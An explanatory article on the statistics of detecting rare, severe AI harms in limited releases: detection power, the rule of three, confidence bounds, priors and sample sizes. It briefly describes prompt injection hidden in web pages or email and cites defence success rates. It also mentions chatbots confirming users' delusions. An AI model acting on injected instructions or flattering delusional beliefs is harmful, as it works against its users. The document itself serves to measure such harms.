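# Detecting rare, severe AI harms in limited releases: statistics and sample sizes

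## Limited releases, rare harms and how exposure is counted

AI developers often give a new system to a small group before they offer it to everyone. A cohort is the group of people or organisations with access during one stage of a release. Staged deployment means release to successively larger cohorts, with a decision before each enlargement on whether to proceed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the usual reason for the practice, which is that developers can fix problems as they appear and gain confidence in the system's safety before a wider audience gets a more capable model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, adds that gradual release may limit the damage when a vulnerability is found.

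Whether a small release is likely to reveal a harm depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose an AI system causes a certain severe harm once in every million user-months, where a user-month is one person's use over one month. If the developer gives the system to 10,000 people and monitors them for a month, the expected number of cases is 10,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.01, and the chance that even one case occurs is about 1%. If the developer then releases the same system to one billion people, the expected number rises to 1,000 cases a month, or about 33 a day. A release of that size is realistic. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week.

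### How limited releases choose their users

The simplest method is a random percentage rollout, which is common for phone apps. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, a guide for Android developers, explains the procedure. For each new release, the developer sets a percentage and the app store randomly picks that share of users, within chosen countries if necessary. Because the selection is random, the cohort resembles the rest of the users, and its harm rate should carry over to them. Google offers staged rollouts only for updates, not for an app's first publication. Halting a rollout stops new users from getting the version but doesn't remove it from those who already have it. An AI system that runs on the developer's own servers is easier to recall, since the developer can update or withdraw every copy at once.

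In a release by invitation, the developer picks the participants. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* describes releases that begin with a few selected deployers, meaning companies that build the model into their own products. Their staff are probably more technical and have clearer purposes than the average member of the public, so a month without observed harms among them is weak evidence about harms among other users.

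When a release takes open applications, testers select themselves. In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began testing an extension that lets Claude act inside a user's web browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a pilot with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan and a waitlist for others. The company asked for trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose computers were not set up for safety-critical or other sensitive work. The remaining Max subscribers on the waitlist got access on 29 September, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome release notes*. The first testers therefore had to pay for the plan, want the product and have little at stake if it went wrong. The last condition was a sensible protection for testers, but it also excluded some of the users for whom an error would have been most serious.

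Developers give vetted access to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI started such a programme for computer security work in February 2026, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it planned to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI says its automated classifiers for risky requests refuse fewer requests from approved defenders. The harm rate in such a cohort therefore reflects both unusual users and unusual permissions, and could be higher or lower than in a public release.

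All four methods assume that the developer knows who has access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) points out that people share passwords and screens, and that a downloadable model may spread much further. The image generator Stable Diffusion began as a hosted service in 2022, and its model files leaked 12 days later. After such a leak, the developer can no longer count users or withdraw the system.

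### Trials, probabilities and detection power

In these calculations, a trial is one unit of exposure, in which the harm either occurs or does not. The harm rate, p, is the probability of harm per trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that an observed rate depends on how testers provoke the system and which rule they use to score a response as harmful, as well as on the system itself. If a stricter judge counts borderline answers as harmful, p goes up even though the model is the same. A rate of one in a million therefore means little until the developer has defined the event.

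The simplest models also require trials to be independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds in another. Suppose two users each face a 1% chance of losing their files. If the losses are independent, the chance that both users lose files is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If a single faulty update would wipe both computers, the chance is one in 100. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) explicitly treats tests as independent inputs from a fixed distribution that represents real use, though real users only approximate this.

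If each of n independent trials has probability p of a harmful event, the binomial model gives the probability of exactly k events as C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. For 100 trials at a rate of 1%, the probability of no event is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the probability of at least one is 63.4%. When n is large and p is small, the Poisson model gives nearly the same answers using only the expected count, m = n × p. The probability of k events is then e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!. In the same example, m = 1 and the probability of no event is e⁻¹, or 36.8%.

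In the example of the 10,000 users, m is 0.01, and the Poisson model gives a 99.0% chance of no case in the month, a 0.99% chance of exactly one and about a 1 in 20,000 chance of two. For the billion users, the same rate of harm gives an m of 1,000, and the count would fall between roughly 940 and 1,060 in 95% of months.

Detection power is the probability that a release reveals a harm that occurs at a given rate. If the developer notices every case, detection power equals 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 1% in the example. A developer can calculate it before anyone gets access. The table shows detection power for the same 10,000 user-months at other harm rates.

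| Harm rate per user-month | Expected cases in the cohort | Detection power | Expected monthly cases at one billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 100 |

Such a cohort works well for detecting harms that affect one user in a thousand each month. It will probably miss the harm two rows further down the table, which would affect 10,000 people a month after full release.

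A confidence level applies to the conclusion a developer draws after the trials. Suppose ten trials pass without harm. If the true rate of harm were 26%, ten harmless trials in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 26%. The 95% means that over many repeated releases, bounds calculated this way would be too low at most one time in 20. For larger samples, a shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same bound.

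### Kinds of harm, and why severity needs its own figure

These models best fit accidental failures, in which the system does something neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as deleting a database or leaking private information. Every task carries a small chance of such a failure, so one becomes more likely as use increases.

Whether a limited release can detect harms to vulnerable users depends on who is in the cohort. An overly agreeable answer may be harmless to most people and dangerous to someone who is losing touch with reality. If 1% of users carry all the risk, a rate of one in a million across all users is one in 10,000 among that 1%, and a cohort of any size that excludes them has no power to detect the harm. Such exclusion can be deliberate and well-founded. For example, Anthropic requires users of its Claude.ai service to be at least 18 because younger people face a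 heightened risk of adverse effects from chatbots.

Misuse harms are those that a user causes on purpose with the system's help. The amount of ordinary use is a poor guide to the danger of such harms, and a single malicious user can be enough to cause one. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* when they tried to estimate trends in AI harms from public data. Their method assumes that risk builds up passively through recorded use, but attackers do not declare their activity and failed attacks go unreported. Of their three worked cases of intentional harm, they could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they could classify voice-clone fraud only by using what they call a rather weak denominator.

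Some harms fit more than one of these categories. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email to make the AI system act against its user. The cause is malicious even though the user has done nothing wrong.

For all of these harms, frequency and severity need separate figures. A fault that costs a user $10 and strikes once in 1,000 user-months has the same expected cost, one cent per user-month, as a fault that costs $10,000 and strikes once in a million. Each would cost a billion users $10 million a month. In a month, the cohort of 10,000 would produce about ten cases of the $10 fault and have a 99% chance of producing no case of the $10,000 fault. An average cost hides the rare, severe harms that the release cannot measure. A pooled count of "incidents" hides them too, since minor events will dominate it.

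A workable alternative is to grade conversations by severity and report how often each grade occurs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this for conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, using the grades none, mild, moderate and severe. They graded "reality distortion potential" as severe, for example, if the assistant confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information.

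### Choosing the unit of exposure

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. A developer can count it in user-months, conversations, messages or completed tasks, and the choice of unit changes the harm rate. OpenAI published estimates in two units in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025).

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
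|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or ideation | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the figure for users is seven times the figure for messages because a user counts if any message in the week shows signs of psychosis or mania, even though most of that user's other messages may not. If 10,000 people sent an average of 70 messages each in a week, 70 of their 700,000 messages would show signs. Those 70 would come from seven people, an average of ten each. A developer who treated the messages as independent trials would claim 700,000 observations and 70 events, when the evidence is closer to 10,000 observations and seven events.

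The shares in the second row differ in definition as well as in units. The share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a useful figure.

A weekly share of 0.07% could mean a monthly share anywhere from about 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to nearly 0.3%, if different people do. The amount of use in a user-month also varies. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product more often and for more kinds of task over time. Six months after signing up, they send about 50% more messages a day, according to company figures in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). A one-month trial with new users could therefore understate the monthly harm rate among established users, if harm rises with the number of messages.

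For some harms, each attack is the natural trial. Anthropic tested its browser extension on 123 prompt injection cases, and its new defences cut the attackers' success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Those rates are per deliberate attack, so converting them to a rate per user-month means multiplying by the number of attacks a typical user meets in a month. At one attack per 10,000 user-months, a success rate of 11.2% would mean about 11 harmful events per million user-months; at one attack per user-month, it would mean 112,000.

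More recent prevalence figures use another unit, the conversation. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of them, and about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. The product and definitions differ from those behind OpenAI's earlier estimates, so comparing the two cannot establish whether matters have improved. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new shares. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had released no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot as of May 2026.

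All these shares measure how often signs appear in conversations, not how often a chatbot caused harm. Many of the users would have been in distress anyway, and the chatbot's reply may have helped them. OpenAI also warns that finding a useful share of such rare conversations means accepting false alarms, and Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm also flags fictional scenes. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000. If one message in 10,000 is a true case, a million messages will yield 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones.

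Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's 0.15% to estimate exposure, meaning the number of conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They then estimated how many of these the chatbot handled badly, by encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. Counting bad responses comes closer to measuring harm than counting exposure does, but a bad response is not itself an injury. From 2024 to 2025, exposure rose from about 4 million conversations to 12 million, and bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, although the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%. Both rates are probably too high, because they rest on OpenAI's results for deliberately challenging conversations, and OpenAI says that error rates in its tests do not represent average traffic.

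Sharma and colleagues found signs that users' beliefs had become distorted, such as users acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower bound because people who are harmed may never return to the chat to mention it.

Reports from users and their families come closer to recording actual injuries. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports, of which 11 mentioned suicidal ideation and four a death by suicide. The reports have no denominator, because nobody knows how much chatbot use they represent. Even a complete count of suicides among users would include some that would have happened without the AI system. The rate at which such events happen without the system is called the background rate.

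## Interpreting a release in which no harm was seen

Suppose the developer finds no case of the severe harm in the cohort of 10,000 users during the month. The true harm rate may still be above zero. A system that harmed one user in 20,000 each month would have about a 61% chance of harming no one in the cohort that month. Finding no harm can only rule out rates high enough to make that result unlikely.

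Statisticians call estimating a rate from zero observed events a zero-numerator problem, and doctors have long faced it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats some older examples, including a surgeon's perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n is the sample size. When r is zero, the margin is also zero, as if the developer knew the rate exactly. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned medical researchers that the common approximate methods do not apply when a study finds no adverse events. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found a similar problem in AI evaluations. In its simulations with 3 to 100 data points, margins based on the central limit theorem were unreliable in many settings.

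### Deriving the rule of three

If the harm rate is p and the n units of exposure are independent, the probability of a clean release is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean release would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. At p = 0.01, for example, it is −0.01005. Putting −p in its place gives

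p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

The 3 depends only on the chosen confidence level. The developer replaces 0.05 with 0.20 for 80% confidence and with 0.01 for 99% confidence. The table applies each constant to the cohort of 10,000.

| Confidence | Constant | Upper bound after 10,000 clean user-months | Monthly cases at that rate among one billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.61 | 1.61 in 10,000 | 161,000 |
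| 95% | 3.00 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 4.61 in 10,000 | 461,000 |

If the developer sees no harm among 10,000 users in a month, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3 per 10,000 user-months. At that rate, a full release to a billion users would harm 300,000 people a month. The true rate could be one in a million, 300 times lower, but the developer cannot learn this from the cohort. Every release of 10,000 user-months with no observed harm gives the same bound, whether the system is harmless or the harm happened not to occur during the release. The bound also assumes that the developer noticed every case.

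Two 95% upper bounds calculated from the same data can differ because of the method used. The rule of three gives a one-sided bound, which puts the full 5% risk of error at the upper end. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% at each end. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a table of exact limits, puts the upper end of that interval at 3.69/n when there are no events. Two developers that each saw no events in a month with n = 10,000 could therefore report different 95% upper bounds, 3 in 10,000 and 3.69 in 10,000.

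Replacing ln(1 − p) with −p is a poor approximation for small samples, so the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better there. In a letter printed in *Comments by Browne and Eddings and Reply* (2002), Browne suggested the approximation 3/(n + 1.7), which people can still work out without a computer.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% bound | 3/n | 3/(n + 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 44.8% |
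| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 25.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 2.95% |

The approximation 3/n always overstates the upper bound, so it errs on the side of caution. The error is negligible for a cohort of thousands but matters for a pilot with ten companies or a dozen expert testing sessions. A much more dangerous error is to put 0.95 in place of 0.05 in the exact formula, as Browne did in a letter that Winkler and colleagues corrected in their reply. That mistake makes the bound about 58 times too low, so 10,000 user-months with no harm seen would seem to rule out any rate above 5 in a million.

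### The rule in medicine and in AI testing

Winkler and colleagues trace the rule to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The article uses the example of a contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent then described 167 patients, none of whom had reacted. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. Even with the old agent, there was a 78% chance that none of 167 patients would react, so the report gave little reason to think the new one was safer.

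Twelve years later, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to keyhole surgery, where surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. These surgeons worried most about injuring a major blood vessel and causing death or the loss of a limb. No such injury occurred in any of the published series that Eypasch and colleagues examined, but the upper bound on its rate ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. One report had called keyhole removal of the appendix "the method of choice". Eypasch and colleagues judged such statements premature or even irresponsible if they rested on single studies.

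*A Look at the Rule of Three* (Jovanovic and Levy, 1997) examines how the rule behaves in small samples and proposes alternatives, some of which use prior knowledge. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that among popular frequentist methods, which use no prior, only the exact one-sided method leads to 3/n. A one-sided Wilson interval, for instance, gives about 2.7/n. A developer who quotes a bound should therefore name the method as well as the confidence level.

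Kaur has proved a related limit for red-team evaluations, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. For any fixed scoring rule and any maximum number of roughly independent trials, there is a harm rate below which finding zero harms cannot count as informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. In the cohort of 10,000, a clean month has a 99% chance if the harm rate is one in a million and a 100% chance if the harm is impossible, so seeing one barely changes the odds between those two possibilities. A clean month does count heavily against a rate of one in 1,000, at which it would have less than a one in 20,000 chance.

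### Bounds after one, two or three events

If the release does produce a case, the same reasoning leads to a new bound, using a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For x observed events, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which x or fewer events would have had only a 5% chance. For one event, it is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no event and the second is the chance of exactly one. Logarithms don't give a simple solution to this equation, but *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions* (Scholz, 2007) shows that the solution is a percentile of the beta distribution. In the statistics program R, the command is qbeta(0.95, x + 1, n − x). When n is large, the bound is again a constant divided by n. The table uses the constants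 from *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, and its three columns of bounds are in cases per 10,000 user-months.

| Cases seen in 10,000 user-months | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound | Monthly cases among one billion users at the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.61 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.74 | 6.64 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 6.30 | 8.41 | 630,000 |
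| 3 | 0.82 | 7.75 | 10.05 | 775,000 |

The first case raises the upper bound by 58%. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* points out that it also moves the simplest estimate of the rate from zero to 1/n, an infinite relative increase. For a severe harm, the change in the lower bound may matter most. After a month with no cases, the rate could be zero. After one case, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is at least 0.05 in 10,000, which would mean at least 5,000 cases a month among one billion users. Each bound has a 5% risk of error, so together they form a 90% interval.

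Clopper and Pearson's bounds are cautious because at many true rates they are wrong less than 5% of the time. Scholz acknowledges that other methods give shorter intervals but prefers the cautious ones for accidents and other rare, undesirable events.

### Predicting the next cohort

A confidence bound does not give the chance of a case of harm in the next cohort. To calculate that, a developer needs a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each harm rate was before the release. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observations to give an updated distribution, called the posterior.

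The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule weights each rate by the chance, (1 − p)ⁿ, that it would have produced the clean record, and the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next m trials are also clean is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over that posterior:

∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After n trials with no events, the chance of at least one event in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). For a single further trial this is 1/(n + 2), which follows from Laplace's rule of succession.

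After 10,000 user-months with no harm seen, the formula gives a 50% chance of at least one case in the next 10,000 user-months. The chance rises to 91% if the developer expands the release to 100,000 users for a month, and to 99.999% with one billion users.

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, recount a long history of discomfort with how little confidence Laplace's rule gives that an unbroken pattern will always hold. Augustus De Morgan noted in 1847 that if 100 instances had followed a pattern and 1,000 remained, the odds were 1,000 to 101 against all the rest following it. He accepted the reasoning but observed that people rarely judge from the count alone. Harold Jeffreys wrote that the low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". It is low because the rule's uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility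 that the exception can never happen. Some AI harms are impossible for a given system. For example, a chatbot with no access to a user's files cannot delete them.

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior that puts half its weight on "never" and spreads the other half uniformly over all possible rates. After n clean trials, the probability of "never" rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of at least one event in the next m trials is then the chance under a uniform prior divided by n + 2. In the example, the chance of any case among one billion users falls from near certainty to about one in 10,000.

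Haldane's prior is far too reassuring for rare harms. The half of it that allows the harm to occur lies almost entirely on rates so high that the harm would have appeared in 10,000 user-months. Only one ten-thousandth of that half lies below a rate of one in 10,000, so a developer who adopts this prior has almost ruled out rare harms before seeing any data. A more realistic prior might keep the 50% on "never" and give 10% each to rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million.

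| Prior | Chance of a case in the next 10,000 user-months | Chance of a case in one billion user-months |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 99.999% |
| Haldane: half "never", half uniform | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| Half "never", half across the five rates | 4% | 39% |

With the third prior, the clean month lowers the chance of harm after full release from 50% to 39%. It almost rules out a rate of one in 1,000. The probability that the rate is one in a million rises from 10% to 12%, because a clean month is more likely at that rate than at higher ones.

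### The case for and against prior knowledge

Reasonable priors tend to lead to similar answers when thousands of events have occurred, but not when none have, as Winkler and colleagues show with a family of priors called beta distributions. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives a 95% bound of about 3/(*n* + 1), almost identical to the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice for people who want to assume as little as possible, gives a bound of 1.9 in 10,000 for 10,000 clean user-months. The bound shrinks towards zero as *a* and *b* do.

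Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform prior, partly because it agrees with the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues object that all these supposedly neutral priors put half their weight on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a rare reaction to a contrast agent. They recommend a prior that reflects existing knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they chose one with a mean equal to the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and a 95% probability that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the upper 95% point fell to 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

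The same example shows how the choice of prior can mislead. The prior counted for only as much evidence as 28 patients, yet the expected risk fell to 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's. Seeing no reactions in 167 patients can't justify such a drop by itself, since that would be unsurprising even with the old agent. The drop comes from the shape of the prior, which put much of its probability on risks very close to zero.

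Eddings, in the second of the two letters, called it dubious to represent ignorance by a probability distribution. He suggested reporting the likelihood, which is how probable the observed result would be at each possible rate. A reader can then keep every rate at which a clean release is at least one-twentieth as probable as it would be at a rate of zero. The highest rate kept is exactly the 95% upper bound, and finding it requires no prior. Eddings agreed that decisions call for realistic priors. Winkler replied that decisions usually have to be made, so researchers should report the likelihood, commit to a prior and show how the answer changes under other reasonable priors.

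For an AI release, the strongest evidence for a prior is often an earlier model's record, but that record is relevant only as far as the new model and its users resemble the old ones. A developer that wants to launch also has an incentive to choose a favourable prior, and the rule of three gives it less discretion. It makes sense to publish the rule-of-three bound for outsiders and to use several priors, including a pessimistic one, when deciding whether to enlarge the cohort.

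### Common misreadings

When no harm was seen, the upper bound depends on how much use the developer observed, so it should not be treated as an estimate of the harm rate. A system with 1,000 user-months without observed harm has an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, and one with 10,000 has a bound of 3 in 10,000. The bounds differ because the developer has observed the first system less, not because it is ten times as dangerous. People who need a small, nonzero estimate sometimes suppose that the first event will happen on the next trial, which gives 1/(n + 1). Scholz considers this a reasonable estimate but calculates that, as an upper bound, its confidence level is only 63%.

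*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining probabilities taken from the rule of three compounds their pessimism. Suppose a developer watches for ten kinds of severe harm and sees none in 10,000 user-months. Adding ten separate upper bounds gives 30 in 10,000, while treating "any of the ten" as a single event gives 3 in 10,000 from the same evidence.

A high estimate can even be the less cautious choice. Winkler and colleagues analysed the case of a newborn who tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. When they used the rule of three to set an upper bound on the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was just under 2%, compared with about 5% using their best estimate of the rate. The upper bound overstated the false-positive rate and so made a real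 illness seem less likely. Similarly, if an automated monitor has never raised a false alarm, staff who use the upper bound on its false-alarm rate to judge its first alert will underestimate the chance that the alert is genuine.

ASTM's industrial standard *E2334-09* (2023) points out that the 95% confidence level applies to the procedure, not to the particular interval it produced. It is therefore not a 95% probability that the system is safe. The probability that the rate lies below the bound depends on the prior. With the prior spread over five rare rates, the probability that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 is over 99.999% after the month with no observed harm, but the probability that the harm never happens is 61%. Even if the rate were certain to be below 3 in 10,000, the system could still be unsafe for a billion people.

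Tuyl and colleagues point out that the 3 in the rule is a bound on the expected number of events, and the actual number can be higher. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, explain the rule as a reminder that three events could well occur among the next n patients even if none occurred among the first n, but more than three could occur too. With a uniform prior, the chance of at least one event in a second cohort of the same size is about 50%, and each additional event halves it. The chance of four or more is therefore about 6%, and of five or more about 3%. For 95% confidence about the actual count, Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four".

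A count of zero for one harm is no evidence about harms that the developer did not count. If the developer defines the event in advance as any severe harm and sees none, the upper bound of 3/n applies to the total probability of all severe harms. That bound doesn't apply if some kinds of failure did occur and the developer wants to know how likely the unseen kinds are. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* develops upper bounds for the total probability of these unseen failure modes. It tests the bounds by simulating 1,000 evaluations, each with 3,000 sessions drawn at random from 4,961 recorded sessions in which the frequency of every failure mode is known. One of its formulas uses the number of failure modes that have appeared exactly once, because if there are many of these, there are probably others that have not appeared at all.

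## Calculating how many users are needed to detect a rare harm

A developer who is still planning a release can turn the calculation round. The developer chooses a harm rate that the release should be able to reveal and the detection power it should have, then solves for the exposure. Detection power is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a power of P requires

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − P) / p

The developer needs about 3/p units of exposure for 95% power and about 1.61/p for 80% power. These constants are the same as in the rule of three.

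To have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in a million user-months, a developer therefore needs 3 million user-months of exposure. With 10,000 users, that takes 300 months, or 25 years. An 80% chance takes a little over 13 years. The table gives the exposure needed for a 95% chance at other rates.

| Harm rate per user-month | User-months needed | With 10,000 users | With 1 million users | With 100 million users |
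|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 months | under a day | under a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months | about a day | under a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 months | 0.3 months | under a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 months (25 years) | 3 months | about a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,000 months (250 years) | 30 months | 0.3 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 30,000 months (2,500 years) | 300 months (25 years) | 3 months |

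The longest times are impossible in practice, since the developer would have replaced the system long before then. The shortest times assume that a million people using the system for a day provide the same evidence as 33,000 people using it for a month. That is reasonable for a fault that can delete files in any session, but not for a harm that builds up slowly, such as a delusion that a chatbot reinforces over several weeks. A single day of use could not reveal such a harm, however many people used the system.

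### When one case is not enough

The table treats a release as successful if a single case occurs, but one case may not be recognised as a harm from the AI system. A user who loses files may think it was their own mistake. A doctor who treats someone in a mental-health crisis may not ask about chatbots. A developer who hears of one case may put it down to coincidence, though two or three similar cases are harder to dismiss.

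If m is the expected number of cases, the Poisson chance of seeing fewer than two is e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m), which falls to 5% at m = 4.74. For a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, m must be 6.30. The upper bounds after one and two observed cases use the same constants. The last two columns of the table apply the 95% figures to a harm rate of one in a million.

| Cases needed for recognition | Expected cases for an 80% chance | Expected cases for a 95% chance | User-months | Time with 10,000 users |
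|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 3.00 | 3.0 million | 25 years |
| 2 | 2.99 | 4.74 | 4.7 million | 40 years |
| 3 | 4.28 | 6.30 | 6.3 million | 52 years |
| 6 | 7.91 | 10.51 | 10.5 million | 88 years |

A developer who planned for 3 million user-months would have a 95% chance of at least one case, an 80% chance of at least two and a 58% chance of at least three. The last row is there because US health authorities paused a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 after six cases of an unusual illness.

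### Harms that also occur without AI

Many severe events happen to people whether or not they use AI. Suppose a type of mental-health crisis affects one person in 1,000 each month. Among 10,000 users, the developer should expect ten cases a month even if the AI system is harmless. Even ten cases would therefore not be evidence of harm, so the developer needs a threshold for raising an alarm.

With ten background cases expected, the chance of 16 or more is 4.9%, so if the developer raises an alarm at 16, a harmless system will trigger it about one time in 20. If the AI system doubles the rate of such crises, the expected number rises to 20 and the chance of an alarm is 84%. If there were no background cases, a harm rate of one in 1,000 would almost certainly have produced at least one case in the same cohort.

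| Background cases expected | Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate | Chance of detecting a 50% increase | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 7% | 14% |
| 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 43% | 84% |
| 100 | 118 | 4.3% | over 99% | over 99.99% |

For larger counts, a formula is easier. Let b be the background rate and e the extra rate that the AI system causes. Over n user-months, the background count has a mean of nb and a standard deviation of √(nb). The developer sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above that mean, for a false-alarm rate of 5%. To have 95% power, the mean with the extra harm must lie 1.645 of its own standard deviations above the threshold. Solving for n gives

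n = (1.645/e)² × (√b + √(b + e))²

Suppose the AI system causes one extra case per million user-months of an event that already happens ten times per million. The developer needs about 114 million user-months to detect the increase, which is 38 times the exposure needed when there is no background rate. With 10,000 users, that would take almost 950 years. When the background rate is much larger than the extra rate, halving the extra rate roughly quadruples the exposure needed, rather than doubling it as it would with no background.

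These figures assume that the developer knows the background rate among people like those in the cohort. If the true expected number were 12 instead of 10, a threshold of 16 would produce false alarms 16% of the time. The 5% false alarm rate also assumes a single check at the end of the month. Checking the running count against the same threshold every day would require a different calculation.

### Adding a randomised comparison group

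A developer can avoid relying on outside figures by giving access to a random half of a pool of willing users and counting the same events in both halves. If the pool is large enough, random assignment should balance differences in age, health and enthusiasm for new technology. A month when these events are more common for everyone would affect both groups. If the developer looks for cases in the same way in both groups, it should miss a similar share of cases in each. If it has more applicants than places, it could run a lottery and use the waitlist as the comparison group.

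The main statistical drawback of a comparison group is that it replaces an assumed background rate with a measured one, which is subject to random variation. Suppose the two groups together produce 30 cases. If the AI system has no effect, each case is equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that 20 or more come from the group with access is 4.9%. If the system doubles the rate, so that ten cases are expected in the comparison group and 20 in the group with access, a test with this threshold has only about a 50% chance of detecting the doubling. To get back to 84%, the developer must roughly double the size of the group with access and recruit an equally large group without it.

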